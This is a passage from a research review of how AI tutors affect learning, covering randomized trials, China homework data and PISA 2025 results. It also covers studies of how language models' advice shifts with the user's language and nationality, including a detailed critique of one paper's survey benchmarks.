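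Researchers can also test transfer by setting a new kind of problem, such as predicting what would happen to the pondweed under green light. They can measure persistence by checking whether students keep trying once the tutor is gone. Or they can judge creative work, such as an experiment that a student designs alone afterward, though markers must first agree on what counts as creative.

Choosing which of these outcomes matters most is a value judgment. A parent thinking of the entrance exam will probably care most about the delayed test, while a teacher who runs long projects will probably care most about persistence and creative work. Someone who expects people to use AI throughout their working lives might even be content with the practice score.

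The parent and the teacher both need evidence of what students learn from AI tutors, but this is where the evidence is thinnest. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) audited research on AI tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that studies often evaluate how a tutor teaches, but far fewer measure what people learn from it. They found especially little evidence on transfer and delayed retention.

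Trials also differ in what they compare the tutor with. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that some compare AI with active alternatives, such as note-taking or human tutoring, and others with students' usual way of working. The same tutor could therefore look effective in one trial and ineffective in another because the comparison was different.

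### An open chatbot and a guided tutor in Turkey

In the best-known trial, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly divided nearly a thousand students in high school mathematics classes in Turkey into three groups. One group practiced without AI. Another used GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, through an ordinary chat window that would give answers. The third used GPT-4 with instructions to give teacher-designed hints and withhold the solution. All the students then took an exam without AI.

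| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These percentages are relative, so a student who would have scored 60 on the exam without AI would score about 50 after practicing with the open chatbot. A school that looked only at practice scores would have considered both tools successful.

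Bastani and colleagues think students used the open chatbot as a crutch, getting through the practice problems without learning to solve them. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) point out in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* that Bastani's team had loaded the homework questions into the system in advance, so students could get answers with almost no effort.

The trial is good evidence that guided mode can avoid most of the harm of answer mode, but not that it teaches more than practicing without AI. Students using guided mode did more than twice as well in practice as those working without AI, but no better on the exam. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realized the guided tutor wouldn't give them the answers.

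GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and current models are far better at mathematics. This should help students who want an explanation. But students who copy will get correct answers more often and have less reason to check them, so better models don't obviously solve the problem.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a newer model, GPT-5, that found a similar effect and also measured persistence. American adults recruited online worked through 15 fraction problems, and some had an AI assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. It then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, people who had had the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone from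 the start solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Part of that gap may come from whom the researchers excluded. They left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were weak at fractions could pass that threshold by copying. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, replaced the threshold with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the gap in problems skipped (10% against 7%) was small enough to be chance. Liu and colleagues report that the pattern also appeared in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

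In the second experiment, participants also reported how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No assistant available | – | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, and that choice probably reflects what they were like, so this table doesn't prove that asking for hints protects people. Those who ignored the assistant did better than those who never had it, even though it can't have taught them anything. The groups had similar scores on the test beforehand, but that test was three easy fraction problems, which can't measure how much someone cares about getting the rest right.

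These adults had no exam ahead of them and earned the same however many problems they solved, so they lost nothing by skipping the last few. A student three weeks from the college entrance exam has much stronger reasons to keep going. Still, in sessions of only about 15 minutes, the experiments measured what people did when a problem was hard, which is more informative than asking them whether they persevere, as PISA does.

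### Making students use the help

If students tend to take answers and move on, designers can try changing what students must do before they continue. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students spent one class period reviewing mathematics for a state test, using software with short videos, practice questions and worked solutions.

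Some students, chosen at random, also had a guided AI tutor. Before a question, it could offer a choice between two first steps, one correct and one based on a common misconception. After a mistake, it took the student through the problem step by step.

The study also randomly assigned some students to a mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. Getting one answer from the tutor gains these students little, because they still face the next question. The four groups therefore had only the AI tutor, only the mastery rule, both, or neither.

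The mastery rule on its own made students look more successful. In the first exercise they completed 4.6 more questions, and the share who got three in a row rose by almost 29 percentage points. Yet a week later, on a test without help, they did no better than students who had been free to move on. Students got only about a quarter of the extra questions right, so they may have been guessing until they got three in a row.

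The AI tutor made students slower and more accurate. Among students without the mastery rule, who could move on freely, those with the tutor completed about one question fewer in the first exercise and spent 1.6 minutes longer on it. After a mistake, they were more likely to get the next attempt right. The tutor made almost no difference to this group's results on the test a week later. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the test question from the first exercise, but no higher on a matching question from a topic they hadn't practiced.

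Three points is a small gain, and the statistical evidence that it reflects a real effect is marginal. But one class period of ordinary practice had raised scores on that question by only about four points, so the tutor added nearly as much again. The comparison was also demanding, since students without AI saw a worked solution after every mistake. The test used the same types of question as the practice, so it did not measure transfer.

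In this trial, drill and guidance seem to have worked well only together. More repetition without explanation produced streaks that didn't last, and explanation had little effect on students who could skip past their mistakes. Supporters of either exam practice or understanding could cite this trial, though its result is still quite uncertain.

### When students use AI as they like

Most students open a chatbot and ask it whatever they want, rather than using a tutor designed by researchers. At Middlebury College in the United States, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some students, chosen at random, could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account ready, while the others could use only sources such as Wikipedia and the library website.

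Free access helped in this experiment. On a test without AI immediately afterward, the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points above the other group's average of 56.3%. A week later it was ahead by 3.9 points, a difference that could more easily be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes also found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, similar to the mathematics gain from the Latin American inquiry programs after seven months.

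The Middlebury students had good reasons to learn, because they knew they would be tested and that their pay depended on how they did. They also gained little by finishing early, since they had to stay until the session ended. Of those who used AI, 61% used it only to help them work, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% used it only to do the work for them. Graders rated the essays this smaller group produced that day 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when the group worked without AI. The group probably had fewer than ten students, so this is weak evidence at most, but it resembles what happened in Turkey.

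Teenagers with homework every week may behave differently. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for 30 months, using school records and a survey about when each student had started using AI. Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

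Scores on high-stakes entrance exams also fell, by 18% for college and 24% for senior high school, though the losses took about two years to appear in full. For most of that time, families who judged progress by homework marks would have seen an improvement.

About four in five AI users seem to have had AI do their homework. They finished faster than the fastest students who didn't use AI, got homework marks that match chatbots' scores on similar questions, and then did badly in exams. Students who used AI but still spent as long on homework as non-users lost little or nothing. Losses were largest in subjects such as politics and geography, at 27%, averaged 22% in science and mathematics, and were smallest in Chinese, at 9%.

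This study compares the change in students' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never started. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the method relies on the assumption that both groups' scores would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful. A student who is losing interest in school, or has just got a smartphone, may start using AI and do worse in exams for the same reason. By June 2025, about 80% of the students used AI, so the comparison depends on an unusual minority who did not.

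The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. A 20% fall in monthly exam marks amounts to an enormous 1.4 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averages over many subjects vary less than marks in a single subject, so the effect would be about half as large if measured against the spread of single-subject marks. Even that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom quarter. I trust the direction of this result much more than its size.

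*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also concludes that AI has reduced both study time and learning. It uses millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform to compare problems that students could easily hand to a chatbot with problems that were harder to hand over, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

Computers don't inherently have this effect. Strömberg and colleagues cite trials in India in which software that adapted practice to each student strongly improved middle school students' performance in mathematics and Hindi. Earlier trials of learning software in rural China often had good results too, but the effects were strong only when the people running the programs monitored how students used the software.

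### Tutors for exams, courses and teachers

AI tutors built for test preparation can be effective. *StudentBench* (2026) reports on 2,383 people who worked on questions from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or no tutor. Gains from AI and human tutoring were statistically equivalent. One AI tutor matched the human tutors at about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for human tutoring. For families who can't afford coaching, the lower cost could matter more than any difference in teaching style. But the study measured success on GRE questions, so it supports AI tutors as exam coaches and doesn't show what else people learned.

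In the largest of the university trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students. Across 7,200 students and three semesters, these tools improved results on supervised, in-person exams, where students could not use AI. This is encouraging, but because instructors built different things, the overall result can't show whether the questions, the explanations or the fit with the course made the difference.

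Teachers also guided the after-school English sessions in the World Bank's trial in Nigeria, where secondary students used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot then running on GPT-4. After six weeks, students in the program scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test that covered English, AI and digital skills, and the gain in English alone was somewhat smaller. The comparison students had no after-school sessions, so extra lesson time and a teacher's attention may account for a good part of the gain.

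Giving AI to teachers can have different effects. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a second Turkish trial, with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in spring 2025. Some teachers got a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum and used it mainly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. After ten weeks, their students found lessons less enjoyable, interesting and important than other students did.

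Average achievement did not change, but it fell among students whose teachers had seemed weaker before the trial, judging by their students' earlier marks. The researchers didn't observe lessons, so they can only guess why. Alp Sungu, who led the trial and also worked on the two mathematics trials in Turkey and Tennessee, suspects that ready-made material lacked the teacher's voice. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial compares this assistant with whatever teachers would have used anyway.

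Whether the assistant did harm depends on the outcome chosen. An official who looked only at average exam scores would conclude that it did none, while a school that wants students to enjoy a subject would count the same ten weeks as a loss.

### Creative work without the tutor

These trials provide much less evidence about creativity. The closest evidence comes from the second essay at Middlebury, which students wrote a week later without AI. Graders rated essays by students who had earlier had access to AI 0.24 standard deviations higher overall, though the difference could be due to chance. The largest gain was in the use of evidence and examples. Graders also assessed accuracy, relevance, organization and style, but not originality, so a sound but entirely predictable essay could score very well.

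Another worry is that students who use the same chatbot will end up with the same ideas. Contractor and Reyes compared the wording of the essays and found that those from the AI group were no more alike than the others, either on the day or a week later. They note that other experiments on AI-assisted writing and brainstorming have found less variety across people's ideas. Their open-ended essay questions may have left more room for different answers, but the introductory reading that all the students shared probably made the essays more alike to begin with.

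We can't tell from either finding what would happen to the Finnish student's project. A tutor that suggests the question, the method and the likely result might leave the student with a better report but less practice at finding a question. Researchers could detect this only by asking the student to plan another project alone some months later and scoring the question as well as the answer.

### What PISA 2025 found about AI use

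PISA covers far more students than any trial, and the students took its tests without a chatbot. In the 2025 round, they reported how often they used AI for four purposes: summarizing a text, researching a new topic, drafting written assignments, and "to help me learn".

The largest reported gap is for drafting. Students who never or almost never had AI draft their text scored 509 in science, while those who used it for drafting daily or almost daily scored 481, according to The Star. This 28-point gap accounts for family background. Students who didn't use AI for the three specific tasks scored about 20 points higher on average than students who did, Schleicher reports.

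According to the OECD, students who used AI once or twice a week to help them learn did about as well as students who never used it for that purpose. Those who used it almost daily did worse, as did those who used it twice a month or less.

The result for that last group is a good reason not to read these gaps as effects of AI. Asking a chatbot for help a few times a year can hardly lower anyone's science score, so the difference must come mostly from who these students are. The same may be true of the daily users, since students who find science hard have more reason to ask for help every day and to let a chatbot write for them.

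Adjusting for family background doesn't solve this, because two students whose parents have similar education and wealth can still differ in how well they read or how much they like school. Family background would also tend to hide a harmful effect, because frequent AI users come from better-off families on average. As with memorization, answers from a single point in time can't show which came first.

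In a few places the relationship is reversed. Schleicher reports that students who had AI draft text weekly or daily outscored their classmates by 24 points in Thailand and 21 points in Macao. Teachers there may set better tasks with AI, or stronger students may have taken it up first. The PISA data don't show which explanation is right, and anyone who rejects a causal reading of the 28-point gap has to reject it for Thailand and Macao too.

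AI use doesn't follow the division between exam-driven and exploratory systems. South Korea and Singapore have large national policies for digital learning, while students in Japan and Estonia use AI less for schoolwork. Across all participating systems, those with more AI use tend to score lower, but differences in use are associated with only 16% of the variation in scores.

The OECD found that students who used AI almost daily, for any of the four purposes, tended to report more curiosity, which complicates the idea that AI makes students passive. But curious students may try more tools. The Star reports that among daily users, those who were regularly asked in lessons to assess information from AI scored 13 points higher in science. Better-off students get more of these lessons, which could explain some of the difference.

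According to Schleicher, the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* concludes from the wider research that educational AI tools can lead to lasting gains, while general-purpose chatbots often don't support deep learning. Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results* reports that the OECD also warns against replacing the productive struggle through which students come to understand something.

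That distinction fits the Turkish mathematics trial but not the results from Middlebury or Tennessee. Students at Middlebury learned more with a general-purpose chatbot, while a purpose-built tutor in Tennessee barely helped students who were free to move on. How students used the tool seems to explain these results better than whether a company had labeled it educational.

### Does guided mode suit one kind of school system better?

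None of these studies was designed to compare how well guided mode works in exploratory and exam-driven school systems, and none shows that it works better in either. Comparing the trial in Turkey with the one in Tennessee doesn't answer the question, because they differ in the students' ages, the model, the type of guidance, the comparison group and the timing of the test.

A proper experiment would give students in both kinds of school system the same tutor, randomly assign them to answer mode or guided mode, and then give them the same tests without assistance. It would also have to be very large. The Tennessee trial, with more than 6,000 students, could barely detect a gain of three percentage points. Two trials of that size, one in each system, probably couldn't distinguish a three-point gain in one from no gain in the other.

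Students who face a closed-book exam might use guided mode more seriously because copying will eventually lower their marks, although the students in central China faced two such exams and most of those who used AI apparently copied anyway. Students in an exploratory system might be more used to working without an answer, but they may also go years without a test that shows them what they haven't learned.

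For now, the evidence on what students learn doesn't justify making guided mode the default in Finland and answer mode the default in China. If anything, the Chinese data suggest that answer mode for homework is a poor choice for families who care about exams. The trials also mostly involve students who have a problem to solve, while the candidate in China asked for a list of twenty facts. Supplying that list doesn't do the candidate's work the way solving a homework problem would, because the candidate still has to memorize it.

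## What values language models show in advice across countries

The candidate in China would probably ask for the twenty facts in Chinese, and the student in Finland would probably ask in Finnish. A language model could give them the same reply in two languages, or it could change its advice depending on the language or on a sentence such as "I am from China". Researchers have looked for all of these patterns, mostly in advice about families, careers and universities, and much less in advice about how to study.

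### Same advice, or advice that depends on who asks

People who write about cultural bias in AI often run together three findings that probably have different causes.

A model may give everyone much the same advice, probably because training has pushed it toward a single default. If it tells every unhappy student to follow their passion, a student in Lagos and a student in Berlin get advice based on the same values, which probably suit one student's family better than the other's.

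A model's advice may also depend on the language it is asked in. A student from Shanghai at an English-speaking school might ask the same question in English and in Chinese and get different advice. In that case, the model has probably learned from Chinese text what advice in Chinese is usually like.

A language model's advice may change when a student names a country. For example, two students may ask the same question in English but get different replies because one adds "I am from India". The model is then relying on what it has learned about people in India, which could be accurate, outdated or a stereotype.

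One model can do all of this to some degree, so an experiment has to vary language and nationality separately to tell the effects apart.

### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports an April 2026 experiment that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas ending with "What should I do?" Newer models have since overtaken all three.

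The dilemma closest to education comes from a student in the second year of a degree that their parents chose and spent their savings and took out loans to fund. The student hates the degree, is failing, and wants to leave for something they have worked on seriously for years. The parents say this would devastate them and humiliate the family. Other dilemmas involve an arranged marriage, a manager's bad decision, and a family that objects to therapy.

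Each dilemma had up to four versions, in English or the local language and with or without a sentence naming the country. The English version with no country named needed only one run per dilemma and model, and its 30 replies served as the entry for the United States. The other three versions, for nine more countries, gave 810 replies. Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then rated all 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the family or group first) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their ratings.

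To judge whether a reply suited a country, the study compared its rating with answers from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of what people in each country say they value. Survey questions have answer scales of different lengths, so the paper gives a formula for converting a country's average answer to the same 1–5 scale:

benchmark = 1 + 4 × (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)

Here x is the country's average answer, and x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest answers the question allows. For example, on a question with answers from 1 to 4, an average of 2.5 becomes 3. The gap is the reply's rating minus this benchmark, so a positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the country's average survey answer.

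In the paper's example, the husband of a newly married woman in India wants her to give up her career. The paper gives India a benchmark of 2.08, so a reply rated 3.9 has a gap of 1.82, almost half the length of the scale.

The average gap across all replies was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. In the table below, the gaps for Nigeria, India, Germany and Japan are as Jeripity Venkata reports them, and the other figures are derived from the paper's tables.

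| Country | Average rating of the advice | Average survey benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 3.2 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.68 |
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.9 | 3.3 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.43 |

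Jeripity Venkata names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps. Nigeria's gap is the largest, but India's is smaller than Russia's, China's and Brazil's. The models also gave India the least individualist advice of any country, so they had adapted to it more than to any other.

The gap between the models' advice and the benchmark varied widely by topic. It was +1.85 for the married woman's career and about +1.8 for the arranged marriage, but −0.26 for the manager's bad decision, where the models tended to advise caution. The advice was clearly more individualist than the benchmark in eight of the ten dilemmas, including the one about the student who wants to leave the degree.

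### What the benchmark actually measures

No person rated the replies, and the two AI judges agreed only moderately. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.575, so one judge's ratings account for about a third of the variation in the other's. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges may also share the biases of the models they were judging. The judges knew which country each reply was for, which could have influenced their ratings, but some evidence suggests it didn't. Nigeria's local-language version was in English, so without a country name it was identical to the American one. The judges gave those replies an average of 4.17 when they thought the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they thought the user was American.

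The benchmark is a much bigger problem because it uses a single survey question to represent each dilemma, and for most dilemmas it is the wrong question. The table compares the paper's labels with the World Values Survey's wording.

| Question | Dilemmas it stands for | Label in the paper | What the survey asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Leaving the degree; the manager; questioning a doctor | Authority | Confidence in the government |
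| 75 | The married woman's career | Gender | Confidence in universities |
| 45 | The arranged marriage; an unhappy marriage | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| 31 | The eldest child moving abroad; reporting a relative | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| 6 | Therapy; a religious event that clashes with work | Religion | How important religion is in one's life |

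Only the label for religion matches its survey question. The paper's figures suggest that it used the wrong data, not just that it printed the wrong question numbers. Japan gets the highest possible benchmark on the question labeled "divorce". Question 45 in the survey actually asks about greater respect for authority, which 80.6% of respondents in Japan said would be a bad thing (World Values Survey, 2023). That would explain a very high figure.

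For the student who wants to leave the degree, China's benchmark is 1.00 and Mexico's is 5.00. Under the paper's labels, these figures would mean that Chinese families defer to authority as much as the scale allows and Mexican families as little. A difference in trust in government is a much more plausible reading. Another question in the survey, on whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life, would have fitted this dilemma far better.

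The formula doesn't seem to have produced the benchmarks either. The paper gives Japan exactly 5.00 on question 45, which would require every respondent to have chosen "bad thing", but the actual answers give about 4.59. For confidence in universities in Germany, the World Values Survey (2023) data give about 2.30, while the paper has 2.09. Perhaps the benchmarks rank countries against one another instead of placing them on the survey's own scale. If so, subtracting a benchmark from a judge's rating doesn't give a meaningful distance.

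Even the Indian example is wrong. It uses 2.08, India's average over all five survey questions, but the paper's table gives 1.00 for the one question that is supposed to apply, which would make the gap 2.9.

These errors affect the best-known result, the reversal for Japan. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models treat Japanese users as more group-oriented than they are because the training text contains an old stereotype of Japan. But the advice for Japan had the same average rating as the advice for China and Mexico, and the gap is negative because Japan's benchmark is so high. On four of the ten dilemmas the benchmark is 5.00, the top of the scale, so no reply could have exceeded it. Jeripity Venkata found an even larger reversal (−0.48) after excluding the dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but that calculation still includes two of the four dilemmas with a benchmark of 5.00.

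The models may well stereotype Japan. When dilemmas written in Japanese also named the country, the average rating fell from 3.90 to 3.63, so the models associated Japan with more group-oriented advice. These benchmarks can't measure whether that advice is out of date.

I would not rely on the +0.76 or any of the gaps between countries. The ratings themselves are more useful because they don't depend on the survey. They show that the models usually leaned toward the individual's own choice, including when the user came from Nigeria or China. They also allow a fairly clean comparison of language with nationality.

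| Version | All countries tested | China | India | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country | 4.23 | – | – | – |
| Local language, no country | 3.94 | 3.95 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Local language, country named | 3.74 | 3.50 | 2.93 | 4.15 |
| English, country named | 3.71 | 3.50 | 3.05 | 4.40 |

Chinese users who wrote in Chinese got somewhat less individualist advice than users who wrote in English without naming a country. Naming China lowered the individualism rating further, to 3.50, whichever language the user wrote in. Writing in Hindi had a large effect even when the user didn't mention India. Naming Germany did not make the advice more group-oriented.

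Language also affected the models' advice differently. With the country named, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more group-oriented in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. These effects are small on a five-point scale, and awkward wording may account for some of the differences, since Google's translation tool produced the non-English dilemmas.

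### What changes with the language

Lu, Song and Zhang found a more consistent effect of language, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025). They gave ChatGPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, a large set of psychological measures and collected 100 answers to each in English and 100 in Chinese. In Chinese, both models gave more weight to relationships and shared norms and were more inclined to explain behavior by its circumstances. Since the American and Chinese models shifted in the same direction, the training text in each language is a more likely cause than either company's values.

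The shift also affected practical advice. When Lu and colleagues asked the models to help choose an insurance company's slogan, the models recommended one about the family's future over one about "your future" more often in Chinese than in English. Telling the models in English to take the role of a Chinese person produced a similar shift.

In an older experiment, reported in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked models to act as an adviser and rate three universities out of 10. In the title's example, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points in English and 10 in Chinese, and the Chinese reply focused mostly on the university's strengths.

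One pair of scores could be due to chance, so the researchers repeated the request with hundreds of groups of three universities, in six languages. They kept two universities the same, one from an English-speaking country and one from elsewhere, and changed only the third. For instance, if Harvard and Kyoto are the fixed pair, Tsinghua and each of its rivals are added in turn. Any difference between the scores of Tsinghua and its rivals can't come from the other two universities in the group.

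To compare languages, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of scores differ in their overall distribution:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P is the distribution of scores in all six languages, Q is the distribution in one of them, and M is the average of the two. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they become more different.

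Scores in one language could diverge simply because the model rates every university higher in that language. The researchers therefore also calculated a home advantage, which is the average score of a country's universities in the local language minus their average score across all the languages.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, English | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
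| Divergence, Chinese | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Home advantage, United States | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Home advantage, China | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Home advantage, South Korea | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

GPT-4 showed almost no preference for American universities when prompted in English, but it still clearly favored Chinese universities when prompted in Chinese. Some of this may be reasonable, since students who write in Chinese are more likely to be able to follow lectures at Tsinghua than students who write in English. But the prompt contained no such reason, and a family comparing universities would be unlikely to expect the ranking to depend on the language of the question.

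These models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the language comparison on current models. The nearest later work is *Where Should I Study?* (2025), which varied the nationality, gender and income of 360 imaginary students. The three small open models it tested favored universities in richer countries. Gemma 7B named 96 different universities, while Llama 3.1 8B named 481. The study did not compare languages, so it can't show whether the Tsinghua result still holds.

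The best evidence on how a model teaches comes from Vietnam. In *Prompting Language Matters*, Doan (2025) gave 40 multiple-choice questions on English verb tenses to the free version of ChatGPT, five times each, with instructions in Vietnamese or English. The questions stayed in English. Two experienced teachers then sorted ChatGPT's explanations into those that relied on a rule or signal word and those that also explained what the tense means.

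When the instructions were in Vietnamese, 45.5% of the explanations were rule-centered, compared with 14% when they were in English. For a sentence containing "now", the Vietnamese reply described the word as a marker of the present continuous, while the English reply described it as showing an action in progress. A student who knows only the marker can pass a multiple-choice test but will have trouble with a sentence that has no marker.

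The pattern was stronger for some tenses than for others. In Vietnamese, 58% of explanations of the past simple were rule-centered, compared with 26% for the present simple, where ChatGPT usually mentioned habits. When ChatGPT added a general comment on the tense, the overall share of rule-centered explanations fell to 35.5% in Vietnamese and 9.5% in English.

Doan suspects that ChatGPT learned this style from Vietnamese websites and books written for exams. That seems plausible, since a model that learns grammar from exam guides will tend to explain it the same way. But the evidence is weaker than the total of 200 explanations per language suggests. ChatGPT seems to have answered each set of ten questions in one reply, so there were perhaps 20 separate replies per language, and explanations within a reply tend to share a style. The teachers could also see which language they were reading.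 Many of the explanations differ by only a few words, so a student might not notice much difference.

Doan advises students to write their prompts in English or to ask about meaning. Asking about meaning is easier for a twelve-year-old with weak English, and it also lets students say when they only need the marker for tomorrow's test.

Language can also change a tutor's behavior without any difference in values. In *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education*, Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had models tutor a simulated student in seven languages and told them not to reveal the answer. GPT-4o revealed it in 2.5% of the English dialogues, 32.5% of the Czech ones and 40.5% of those in Telugu, a language spoken mostly in India. The gap between English and Telugu more likely reflects weaker tutoring in Telugu than a different view of how Telugu speakers should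 be taught, because the student also reached the right answer less often in Telugu, in 77.5% of dialogues against 96% in English.

The choice of model made an even larger difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash revealed the answer in 4% of the Telugu dialogues, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 84% of the English ones. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may have closed the gap between languages. The comparison still gives reason for caution about the Vietnamese result, because a model may rely on short rules in a language it handles less well.

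### What changes when someone names a country

Cultural prompting means telling a model which country or culture the user comes from so that it adapts its answer. Most experiments on it instead tell the model to answer a survey as if it were a person from that country, then compare its answers with those of real people. A tutor has to advise a Finnish student rather than impersonate one, so these experiments show what a model has learned about a country more than how it would treat someone from there.

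*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) is the broadest of these studies, covering ten models, 63 survey questions and 11 languages. Naming a culture brought the models' answers closer to those of real people than switching to the local language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. This fits the Chinese figures in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. Even with a culture named, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

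Japan's place on that list doesn't fit the view that the models' default values are simply Western. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics, and Japanese respondents may also tend to choose answers near the middle, which would make the two look alike on a questionnaire even if they shared few values.

Cultural prompting works better with some models than with others. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1 moved much closer to the values of several countries when given a nationality, while Claude Opus 4, Mistral Large and the older DeepSeek-V3 did not come close to any country's values with or without one. None of the eight came close to China's values, although two of them were Chinese. A Chinese school may therefore not get Chinese values by choosing a Chinese model.

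General values are also very different from views about education. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, May 2026) compared models with 278,383 teachers who answered an OECD survey. The teachers rated statements about AI in schools, such as that it helps them adapt material to students' abilities or that it suggests unsuitable teaching approaches. These statements did not specify which approaches are suitable, so the comparison concerns teachers' opinions of AI, not their style of teaching.

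Teachers' views varied widely by country. Those in Vietnam saw large benefits and few risks, while those in Finland and the other Nordic countries saw smaller benefits and more risks. When asked to answer as a teacher from no specified country, the models mostly reported both large benefits and large risks, a combination that Tao and colleagues did not find in any country.

Naming a country in the prompt helped little. On the four-point scale, Gemini 3 Flash's average distance from teachers' views of the benefits fell from 0.82 to 0.70, or from 0.56 to 0.50 when it reasoned at length. GPT-5.2 improved slightly on risks, but only with long reasoning. Claude 4.5 Haiku got worse on risks, and with long reasoning it got worse on benefits too. Grok 4 Fast's distance on risks rose from 0.21 to 0.30 with long reasoning.

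Gemini ranked the countries in roughly the right order by how much value teachers see in AI, but its ratings were too high nearly everywhere. Its ranking had a correlation of about 0.7 with the real one. The ratings evidently reflected that Vietnamese teachers are keener on AI than Finnish ones, but understated how wary the Finnish teachers are. A tutor with the same weakness would adjust in the right direction for a Finnish school, but not nearly far enough.

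*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) comes closer to addressing the contrast between rote learning and exploration. It compared questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that models wrote when told to assume they were from those countries. The style of people's questions varied between countries more than twice as much as the style of the models' questions, and the models' questions were most similar to those asked by people in Western countries.

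Borah and colleagues also counted types of words to test the common expectation that questions from East Asia reflect rote learning and Western ones a more exploratory style. Neither the people nor the models showed a clear pattern. These data therefore give developers no reason to expect narrow, factual questions from Chinese students. However, word counts are a crude way to detect a style of learning, and people who post questions online for fun are probably more curious than their classmates.

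### The missing test of study advice

None of this work tests what models advise students in different countries about drilling, exams or creativity, and no published experiment seems to. The closest dilemma is the one about the student who wants to leave the degree, but that student is asking whether to obey their parents. The university ratings concern where to study, and the Vietnamese experiment covers four verb tenses and one version of one chatbot.

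A model's individualism also doesn't reliably predict its study advice. A model that puts the student's own choice first might encourage the candidate in China to drop the drill and follow their curiosity, or it might send the twenty facts immediately because that is what the candidate chose. A more group-oriented model could recommend an evening of past papers for the family's sake, or a project with classmates.

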